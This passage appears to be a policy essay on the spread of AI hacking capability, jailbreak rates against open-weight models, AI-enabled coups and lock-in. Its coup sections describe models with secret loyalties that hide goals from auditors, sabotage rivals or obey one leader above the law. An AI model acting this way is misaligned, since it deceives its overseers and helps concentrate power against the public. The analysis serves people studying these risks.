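| 7 months | $38 | $75 |
| 1 year | $13 | $42 |
| 2 years | $1 | $11 |

Even at the slower rate, cost soon stops being an obstacle, and the main limit becomes access to a model that will do the job. A criminal could not buy this break-in for $168 in December 2026, because AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off and the version on sale has them on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. The price would apply to everyone once an open-weight model is equally good. Based on AISI's figure of a 4 to 7 month lag for open-weight models, that would happen between March and June 2027.

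The calculation also assumes that the target's defenses don't improve. A dollar in December 2028 would buy an attack that worked on a network from December 2026, but by then the network's owner could also have paid a dollar for a similar model to find the security holes. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Finally, the $168 covers only the use of the model, and a thief would still have to choose a victim, turn the stolen data into money and avoid the police.

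### What slows the spread

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, its researchers wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude.

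Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making open-weight rivals look reckless. The phrase "similar abilities" also leaves room for a gap. On Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 had reached only the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But the general course of events is undisputed. The restriction gave defenders a head start of some months and could not have given them much more.

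Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, while chosen security partners examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting that requirement. A company that restricts a release decides who gets to repair their systems first. Anyone who prefers a restricted release to open spread accepts some Developer control in return for more time to make repairs.

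Limited access to chips also slows the spread of advanced AI. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, and most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy the most advanced chips. Until recently they could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that losing this access entirely would double the time between Moonshot's major releases, to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

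Suppose each new Moonshot model arrives 64 days behind the closed leaders, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the lag grows from about two months to about eight before the next model resets it, and with yearly releases it grows to about fourteen. Moving from six-monthly to yearly releases therefore raises the average lag from about five months to eight, unless another publisher releases a comparable model in between.

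One probably would, at least in part. Amazon is American and faces no such limits, and Mozilla reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Enforcement is also uncertain. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) reports that Huang told a hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Chip rules also can't be used to recall a model that people have already downloaded. A Lawfare article concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everyone to run something as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That seems right if the aim is to keep the models from criminals for good, but both brakes have worked as a way to gain a few months for repairing software.

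### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals began to use these tools in earnest in the autumn. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count.

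In the same weeks, researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws that people spoke of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called it the moment when the risks started to materialise. But people can fix flaws once they are disclosed, and Lambert took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

The British agency found nothing novel in the attacks, which were only faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is the best evidence on how much harm the spread of AI has done so far, and it suggests that the harm has fallen mainly on organisations that neglected known precautions. A great many organisations do neglect them, including hospitals and small firms that can't easily change.

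Extending that judgement to the next generation of models would be a mistake. The simulated network in AISI's test followed many of the recommended practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time. The attacks that good practice stopped in autumn 2026 came from weaker models, or from stronger ones with their safeguards on. If the lag holds, the agency will be able to say by the summer of 2027 whether good practice also stops a model of Astra's class without safeguards.

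### The case for many AIs

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk that AI brings. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up on family stories of a government that lied routinely. He thinks people with this kind of background fear concentrated control of AI more than they fear its spread.

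Naam argues that operating systems became near-monopolies because users were locked in to them, whereas someone who dislikes one AI model can easily switch to another. He therefore considers several competing closed companies much safer than one, even without open weights, which would make a monopoly harder still. He also argues that the people who run websites, hospitals and power grids far outnumber the partners on any approved list, and can't protect themselves with tools they aren't allowed to use. Finally, he would like people to check AIs with other people's AIs, which requires there to be many AIs.

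Naam's shorter essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts this plural world with a singleton. He argues that people who want to concentrate AI in a few trusted hands should supply extremely strong evidence, because the fear of tyranny rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He expects accidents and crimes in a plural world, as with every technology since the printing press, but thinks the gains will outweigh them.

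Naam's argument is persuasive for present models but weaker as a general rule, because societies could survive the accidents from which they learned about the technologies in his history. One reader of the essay objected by asking him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam's two futures also leave out the possibility that several accountable parties hold advanced AI, rather than one ruler or billions of unsupervised users.

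Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes making spread safer by speeding up technologies that help defenders rather than attackers. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* gives examples such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air to protect against engineered diseases, software that is much harder to break into, better ways to check claims, and supplies that keep working in a disaster. He argues that where defence is easy, people can stay safe and free without a powerful authority over them, as in Switzerland, whose mountains protected it.

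Buterin thinks a society should make itself hard to harm before it relaxes about the spread of advanced AI, rather than simply handing out models. He also doubts that a world of many equal AIs would stay equal, because his work to keep Ethereum decentralised taught him how easily one participant comes to dominate.

In software, one repair can protect every user of a program, which gives defenders a huge advantage, but the repair takes time to arrive. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model used the fixes to identify the flaws and work out how to attack them, and it compromised six recent releases of the browser. Firefox's makers could shorten that delay fairly cheaply. Defences against a new disease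 would take far longer to deliver than a software update, because they would have to reach people's bodies and buildings.

### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom doubts that defence can always keep up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care, since scientists could not know the colour in advance.

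His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would do it out of hatred or madness, or for blackmail, and no city would be safe. Real bombs are much harder to make, but only because physics happens to work that way.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. He defines that condition as one in which states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He sets the bar for devastation at something like the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but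 he does not claim to have shown that it is true.

The hypothesis doesn't include the odds that any particular technology will be a black ball, so nobody can use it to decide whether to publish a given model. On the evidence up to autumn 2026, AI-assisted hacking is a grey ball. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic might be a black one, and publishing its weights would make it available to everyone at once. Bostrom's remedies are also unattractive, because they include policing thorough enough to amount to mass surveillance.

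### A gun that can change

Seth Herd, who writes on AI risk, has a similar worry about Naam's kind of world. Supporters of spread sometimes compare it to private gun ownership. Citizens with rifles can't defeat an army, but they make it harder for a government to oppress them. Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the comparison fails because a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas an AI that can improve itself or invent weapons is "more like a gun that can turn into a nuke".

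Herd argues that old balances of power lasted because nobody could quickly create a new kind of power. If many people hold an AI that can, defenders have to anticipate every weapon that any of them might invent, while an attacker needs only one that works. Whoever strikes first may gain a great deal, so the arrangement favours the most ruthless. Having a few actors with better AI police the rest would not solve this, according to Herd, because those few could use the same superiority to rule, and the public would lose the protection that spread was supposed to give it.

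The last step is the strongest, because it applies even if defence works. But it is less certain that policing always turns into ruling. A body might be strong enough to stop anyone from building a weapon and still answer to courts and voters, as police forces do in many countries. Herd admits that such an arrangement may exist, but complains that supporters of spread seldom describe one in detail.

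Two of Herd's concessions greatly narrow the dispute. He favours open spread of today's models, and would like power to be widely distributed until AI threatens everyone's existence. Naam would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. So they largely agree about GLM-5.3, but disagree about whether such a dangerous model is coming and who should have to prove it.

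Herd also concedes that he would be undecided between spread and concentration if AI could be relied on not to turn against its owners. He sides against spread because more people racing to build powerful AI means more chances for one of them to build an AI that obeys nobody. A reader who assumes that AI does what its controllers intend should therefore not cite Herd as a firm opponent of spread.

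Publication is permanent, so a policy of publishing everything until models become too dangerous works only if someone can recognise a dangerous model before its weights are released. AISI's experience suggests this is difficult. When the Astra models beat the hardest network the institute had ever built, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". A delay like Z.ai's, with outside testers and a real possibility of cancelling the release, would do the public little harm and leave time to correct mistakes, though two weeks is probably too short.

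### Weights without data centres

Having a model's weights gives a person less power than supporters and opponents of spread both tend to assume, because few people own a machine that can run a large model. GLM-5.3's weights are 320 billion numbers, which fill 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Heavy compression might halve that, but an ordinary home computer has only 16 or 32 gigabytes. Most people who use such a model therefore rent time on someone else's machines. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

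People who run open-weight models on rented computers can lose access, because the host can see who is paying and a government can order it to cut someone off. Open weights that run in a few companies' data centres are therefore easier to control than the word "open" suggests. Small models can run without a host. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. This helps the farmers but doesn't give them a share in governing AI.

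Open weights also don't let everyone run a model equally often. AISI estimated that one long hacking run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so a person with $1,000 could pay for 21 runs and a company with $1 billion could pay for nearly 22 million. Whether this matters depends on the task. For a criminal who needs to get into one network once, 21 attempts may be enough. But whoever can run the most copies has an advantage in scientific research, running an economy, policing a country and defending all of its networks. Spreading AI to everyone therefore distributes the power to do harm more evenly than the power to govern or get rich.

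The public does gain some power over the sponsors. According to AISI, users of open models can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no company can alter or withdraw. The open models it tested were also cheaper than comparable closed ones. One task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. As long as a company needs customers, those who can leave have some power over it when it wants to raise prices or impose new rules.

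The spread of open models depends on a few organisations that can afford to train large models and choose to give them away. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can adapt these models but can't easily make the next one. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon stopped publishing, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the most advanced ones.

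## How one person could come to rule through AI

If a few organisations keep the best models and can run the most copies of them, someone at the top of a company or a state might try to rule through AI. Earlier rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in detail how AI might remove that need. The researchers think a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

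The report's argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to take power, such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the report came out in April 2025. AI has become much better at hacking since then, as the Astra tests showed, but no army yet has machines that could replace all its soldiers.

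Such an AI would matter partly because one company could run so many copies of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. The copies would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, one organisation would have the equivalent of a large country's workforce.

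### Doing without supporters

The leader of an institution could replace its staff with AI that obeys only the leader, which the report calls singular loyalty. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. The AI will carry out unethical orders that break no law, including some that later help a person take power. In another scenario, an army hurriedly buys robots during a dispute with a rival state. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which they should obey when the two conflict.

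The main obstacle to one person ruling through an AI army is scrutiny from legislators, journalists and officers, who would object loudly to an army that obeyed one person. But the head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so the AI can't be built to refuse all of that person's orders. It would have to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, perhaps in a constitutional crisis in which the authorities disagree. Present military systems leave that judgement to human operators, and commanders may not trust a machine with it.

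An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In demonstrations, researchers have already trained models to hide their goals. In 2025 this deception was crude and easy to find, and training a model took so many skilled people that someone would probably have noticed an attempt to add a secret loyalty. If AI takes over AI research, far fewer people will be able to notice. An AI that designs its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them, so an army that tests a system before buying it may be testing too late.

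Detection is the main obstacle to a secret loyalty, and it will also improve. Forethought worries that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or that the company would not let them see the training data and the model's inner workings. Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

The report's remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A leading company may have far better AI than its rivals, and fewer people within it could have access over time. Many researchers now need the newest model to do their jobs, but once AI does those jobs, only the leaders will need it. A chief executive might demand a version without restrictions or monitoring, citing productivity, and a president might demand one, citing national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse either.

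These conditions make one another easier to bring about. A chief executive with an AI workforce that openly obeys no one else could order it to build secret loyalties into later systems. Someone with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser could ask it how to persuade an army to accept machines that obey one person. Secretly loyal systems could then preserve that exclusive access by working badly for everyone else or giving opponents bad advice. Forethought illustrates the combination with a story set in 2030, when the US government puts all advanced AI development under one director. The director replaces the researchers with obedient AI, and the army ends up with weapons that are secretly loyal to the director. The story depends on the government having closed or absorbed every other project, because a competent rival might have found the hidden loyalty.

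### Routes through the armed forces

The report describes four ways military AI could let someone take power without persuading any soldiers. The table lists the conditions for each and the obstacles to it, some of which are inferences from the report's argument.

| Route | What it requires | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The machines openly obey one leader above the law | An army that has widely adopted machines able to fight without soldiers, under vague or lopsided rules about whose orders count | Officers and legislators who insist on a lawful chain of command; machines that refuse illegal orders |
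| The machines secretly obey an outsider | The same degree of automation, and a hidden loyalty that passes every test | Auditors with strong AI of their own; several independent suppliers |
| An intruder takes control of the machines | The same degree of automation, and hacking ability far beyond the defenders' | Defenders with similar AI; a mixture of systems that do not share the same flaws |
| Someone builds a private force fast and in secret | A huge lead in weapons research, and automated factories | Factories, materials and electricity use that outsiders can see; a state that acts early |

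Only the private force could succeed before the army had automated much of its own fighting, so careful military purchasing would not prevent it.

The danger could arise even in an army that was only partly automated. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. Human officers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so a block of machines certain to obey the plotters would make every officer think the coup more likely to succeed. A few thousand machines might therefore be enough to win over undecided officers, even if they couldn't defeat the rest of the army.

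The least certain part of the argument is how soon armies would hand over so much. Generals have an obvious interest in remaining necessary. According to the report, millions of AI researchers would improve weapons so quickly that armies would expect to lose the next war if they held back, and would dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. That is believable during a tense rivalry between great powers, but much less so in calmer times.

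### Coups and elected leaders

AI could also help with older methods of taking power. The leader of an ordinary coup would still need soldiers, but could use AI to plan, to spread propaganda and to judge who might join. An elected leader could instead remove the checks on the office one at a time, using AI to search for weak points in the constitution and to help with surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents. In the report's example, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and requires it to put presidential directives first, with minimal checks that they are legal. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but AI takes over the work of those who left, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

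Stead and Hobbs add that a government could gain a decisive advantage over its citizens by combining AI with the security services it already has. On that view, a president might not need the best AI in the world, but a company leader would, because companies have no police.

An elected leader faces more obstacles than a coup plotter does, including elections, courts, regional governments and rivals in the leader's own party. But the leader can take smaller steps, each of which may be lawful or at least arguably lawful. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Exposing corruption does more to weaken a ruler who needs voters or officials than one whose administration would keep running without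 their support.

Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect if AI could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually dismiss even the people who had helped with the takeover. A general or party leader who understood this would have a strong reason to refuse to help while refusing could still make a difference. But it is doubtful that they would understand it in time, because the ruler would presumably promise each of them an exception.

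The Single ruler scenario is more extreme if it covers the whole world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a short companion to the report, suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there. Besides the domestic obstacles, that person would have to overcome resistance from foreign states, some of them with nuclear weapons, and so could take over one country without ever ruling the others.

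### An estimate of 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and AI reliably doing what its controllers intend.

Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company's own leader add up to only about 8 per cent. The main obstacle to them is the company's home government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and can stop it. Cotra and her critics disagree about whether a company or its government would win such a contest, and nonplus mostly expects the government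 to win. A president who works with the company removes that obstacle, which helps explain why the partnership ranks so high.

The 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. To get the overall chance of the outcome, a reader has to multiply the figure by the chance that both assumptions hold, then add the chance of the outcome in the other cases. Someone who gives superintelligence this century an 80 per cent chance, and solved alignment a 50 per cent chance if it arrives, would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 23, or about 9 per cent, before that addition. The definition also differs from the Single ruler scenario. It includes control by twenty-four people, who would not be a single ruler if they distrusted one another and could each block a decision. A dictator who holds only one country doesn't count towards the 23 per cent, even though that country's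 citizens would still live under one ruler.

nonplus is open about where the numbers come from. The ranges are wide, and the estimates mix gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. A model of that kind can expose an inconsistency between someone's beliefs, but it can't supply evidence that the beliefs lack. Other people's judgement leads them elsewhere. A post on the forum LessWrong, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives more than 50 per cent to stable autocracy as the default result of present trends, and uses a simulation to suggest that the time for preventing it runs out around 2027. Its author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways and lists them. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a stable autocracy can have hundreds of people at the top, but readers should not treat either as a measurement.

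### Taking one route apart

A reader can test such a number by multiplying the chances of each step in one route, as with the fictional plot earlier, and then changing the guesses one at a time. The table does this for a democratic head of government who works with a leading AI company. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Forethought. With the middle guesses, the route has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 2.6 per cent.

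| Step | Middle guess | Low to high | Whole route if only this guess changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in a democracy has a wide lead when superintelligence arrives | 70% | 40% to 90% | 1.5% to 3.4% |
| The head of government is willing to take unchecked power | 30% | 5% to 60% | 0.4% to 5.3% |
| The company's leaders cooperate | 50% | 30% to 80% | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| The state adopts AI that puts the leader's orders above the law | 50% | 30% to 80% | 1.6% to 4.2% |
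| Courts, legislators, staff and foreign states all fail to stop it | 50% | 30% to 80% | 1.6% to 4.2% |

The leader's willingness matters most here, because reasonable people's estimates of it could differ by a factor of twelve. The route has a probability of about 0.05 per cent if every guess is at its low end and about 28 per cent if every guess is at its high end. Because that range is so wide, the second digit of "23" deserves little weight.

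Dependence between the steps can matter as much as the probability guessed for each one. A leader who wants unchecked power will appoint officials who favour it, reward companies that cooperate and punish those that don't. If this raises the probability of each of the last three steps to 80 per cent, the probability of the whole route rises to nearly 11 per cent, four times the original figure. Multiplying the chances for an average, law-abiding leader would therefore underestimate the risk from one who seeks unchecked power.

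Later steps can also affect earlier ones. Forethought suggests that leaders might only think of seizing power if they see a clear opportunity. If so, firm rules about military AI would lower the chance of the second step as well as the fourth. The total chance also grows over time, because many heads of government could hold office this century. If two in succession each had an independent 2.6 per cent chance, the total would be about 5 per cent.

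This table could lead a reader to count one obstacle several times, the mistake described earlier. If the company has already agreed to build what the leader wants, the state may adopt it almost automatically. Treating the two steps as separate even chances would then halve the final probability for no good reason.

### Would a democracy's victory prevent tyranny?

Many Americans who favour faster AI development argue that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence first, China will, and authoritarian rule will spread. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. The argument was still current in November 2026, when GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* asked a former White House adviser whether the country could win without putting its own democracy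 at risk.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply by starting from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give the state that controls it a decisive advantage over foreign armies. They argue that only a few people would control it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. Those people would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Democracy would then survive only through their goodwill and competence.

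An overwhelming advantage over other countries is more likely to give a leader power at home if it comes from superintelligence than if it comes from atomic bombs. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and no president used them to rule at home. Superintelligence could arrest judges, run ministries and watch crowds through robots and software, which atomic bombs can't do. Whether one person could use it to rule still depends on who can give the orders. If several bodies had to approve any use of the system inside the country, a state could have an overwhelming advantage abroad that no single official could turn on the public.

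Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave time for such safeguards. A superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier refuses an illegal order, and somebody would have to work out what that means in practice. A racing government would build the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public, and it could use the race to justify any shortcut.

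They agree that a world led by a United States that stayed democratic would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they argue that winning the race does not guarantee that it would stay democratic. The November estimates partly support both sides, since the two routes with the largest estimates are an autocracy winning the race and a democracy's leader seizing the power that winning brings.

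Whether a crash programme would help depends on how the two dangers trade off. The total risk is

P(democracy first) × P(its leader takes over) + P(autocracy first) × P(its leader rules the world).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a democracy has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first without a crash programme, and that finishing first carries a 10 per cent chance of capture from within. If an autocracy finishes first instead, the chance of one-person rule over the world is 60 per cent. The total risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25 per cent. A crash programme raises the democracy's chance of finishing first to 85 per cent, which cuts the autocracy's part of the total from 18 percentage points to 9. The programme lowers the total only if the chance of capture from within stays below about 19 per cent. Supporters of a race usually argue about the chance of finishing first and seldom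 give a figure for capture.

Katzke and Futerman also deny that the race is inevitable. They compare it to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is better if *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

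The paper's argument about capture at home is a reason to doubt those scores. It treats the state as one player that gains little from winning alone, but the leader making the decision might gain a great deal, because winning would free them from domestic opponents. If a leader privately scores a lone victory at 12, racing is better for that leader whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to hold back would then need support from people who could overrule the leader.

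### "Almost nobody wants a dictator"

Voters, soldiers, judges, most executives and most of the ruler's own party would lose from one-person rule. With so many potential opponents, it may seem that such a plan would fail as soon as anyone noticed it. This is more convincing because power is widely spread today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by Hadshar, notes that electoral democracies are home to over two billion people, that even the largest economy takes in at most a quarter of global income, and that every company's share is below 1 per cent.

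Hadshar says people might reach this outcome without ever choosing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, she describes a future America that still holds elections. The candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, and voters go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, without a coup that anyone could resist, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody else reads and believes. Hadshar also doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries, at human speed, will restrain people who have vast AI workforces.

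*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that oligarchs or anyone else seek power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people's labour and consent. As AI becomes the cheaper or better choice in one job after another, those who insist on keeping humans involved lose out to those who don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Companies that profit from the change can spend the money defending it in politics and the media.

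These are good replies to the claim that an unpopular outcome can't occur, but they give weaker support to the Single ruler scenario. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the public loses influence, but no particular person has to gain it. Hadshar's oligarchs are closer to a corrupted form of Developer control, and they would become a single ruler only if they acted as one and nobody could remove them. If a candidate could win one of the elections on a promise to break up the arrangement, take office and carry out that promise, power would still be contestable, even if voters rarely contested it.

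The objection also depends on people who share a dislike acting on it together, which soldiers in past coups often failed to do. Voters who want their own party's leader to win a fight with the courts may support each step toward dictatorship without wanting dictatorship itself. So general opposition to dictatorship offers less protection than it seems to, unless people turn it into rules before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking them. Forethought makes a hopeful version of this argument, that even very powerful leaders have good reason to support strong safeguards now because they don't know who would come out on top.

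### Warning signs

Most of the conditions for a takeover would leave traces in contracts, laws, budgets or staff lists before anyone used them. An observer could look for the following:

- An army orders machines that can fight without soldiers, and the contract or doctrine doesn't say what they should do when a leader's order conflicts with the law.
- A head of government uses an emergency to put AI into ministries or the police without review by the legislature or the courts.
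- Officials resign or refuse an order, and the government replaces them with AI instead of with other people.
- A government merges the leading AI projects into one, under a director whom few people can question or dismiss.
- Executives or senior officials get versions of a model without restrictions, and nobody keeps a record of how they use them.
- The number of people inside a leading company who understand and can inspect its newest system falls sharply.
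- A company gives a president's office better AI than it gives the legislature, the courts or the opposition, or receives immunity from some law in return for its help.
- A leader attacks the independence of courts, election officials or the press while any of the other signs is present.

Several of these signs have innocent explanations, so any one of them is weak evidence. A company may restrict access to a dangerous model to keep thieves out, and a ministry may use AI because it is cheaper. Restricted access is more worrying when outside review also weakens, because security can justify the restriction but seldom justifies keeping no record for a court or a legislative committee.

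The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some officials want fewer limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses that matter here. Görgen points out that when President Trump signed the companies' "morally binding" commitment, self-regulation became state policy rather than the companies' own gamble. But the government still has several AI suppliers, and the dispute reached the courts and the press.

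A secret loyalty would leave few such traces, because a system that has one behaves normally until the person it serves calls on it. The best an outsider can do is ask who could find one. If independent auditors can examine the training data and the model itself, and have AI nearly as good as the developer's, they have a real chance of finding a hidden loyalty. A clean report is very weak evidence that there is none if only the developer can check its systems.

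## Would any of the three last?

Someone who seizes power by one of these routes could still lose it within a month. An outcome is reachable if a believable series of events could lead to it, and stable if it would survive the shocks that follow. The two depend on different conditions. Cortés, for example, had enough allies to conquer Mexico but couldn't stop the Spanish crown from sending a viceroy to govern it. Writers on AI use the term "lock-in" for an outcome that almost nothing could reverse.

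An arrangement for controlling AI has to survive at least five kinds of shock. People the controllers depend on may defect. The controllers will die or retire and need successors. Outsiders may attack. A new technology may make the old source of power worthless. And the controllers may change their own minds, as Soviet leaders did in the late 1980s when they stopped using troops to keep Eastern Europe communist.

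### How small yearly risks add up

If an arrangement has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 per cent a year, it has about an even chance of ending within 34 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. At 0.1 per cent, its chance of lasting a century is about 90 per cent.

| Chance of collapse each year | Even odds of ending within | Chance of lasting 24 years, to the end of 2050 | Chance of lasting a century |
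|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 29% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 34 years | 62% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 89% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 98% | 90% |

Even at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a ruler has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. A risk that low is also hard to achieve, because the yearly risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each kind of shock. Suppose each of the five kinds contributes 0.4 percentage points to a total of 2 per cent. A ruler who eliminates defection, succession crises and changes of mind still faces a risk of 0.8 per cent a year from foreign attack and new technology, and has a 45 per cent chance of lasting a century. To reach 0.1 per cent, the ruler has to reduce all five risks.

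The rate may also rise sharply for a while. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the danger from new technology grows in proportion to the pace of progress, progress ten times as fast would raise a risk of 0.4 per cent a year to 4 per cent. An arrangement would then have about a one in three chance of collapsing within ten years for that reason alone.

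Nobody knows the yearly chance of ending for a kind of rule that has never existed. Someone who thinks 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should work out the chance of lasting a century at each rate and average the results, which gives 52 per cent. Averaging the rates first gives 35 per cent, which is too low, and the proportional error grows over longer periods. Nearly all the chance of lasting a thousand years comes from the possibility that the rate is 0.1 per cent, so a long-range forecast depends mostly on whether AI could make power that secure.

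### How AI could keep one person in power

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that control over advanced AI could last. They argue that human-level AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or longer. Computers can store information in many copies and correct errors, so the values need not decay. AI systems can check one another and be replaced from stored copies if they drift. If the institution already has overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider can overturn it.

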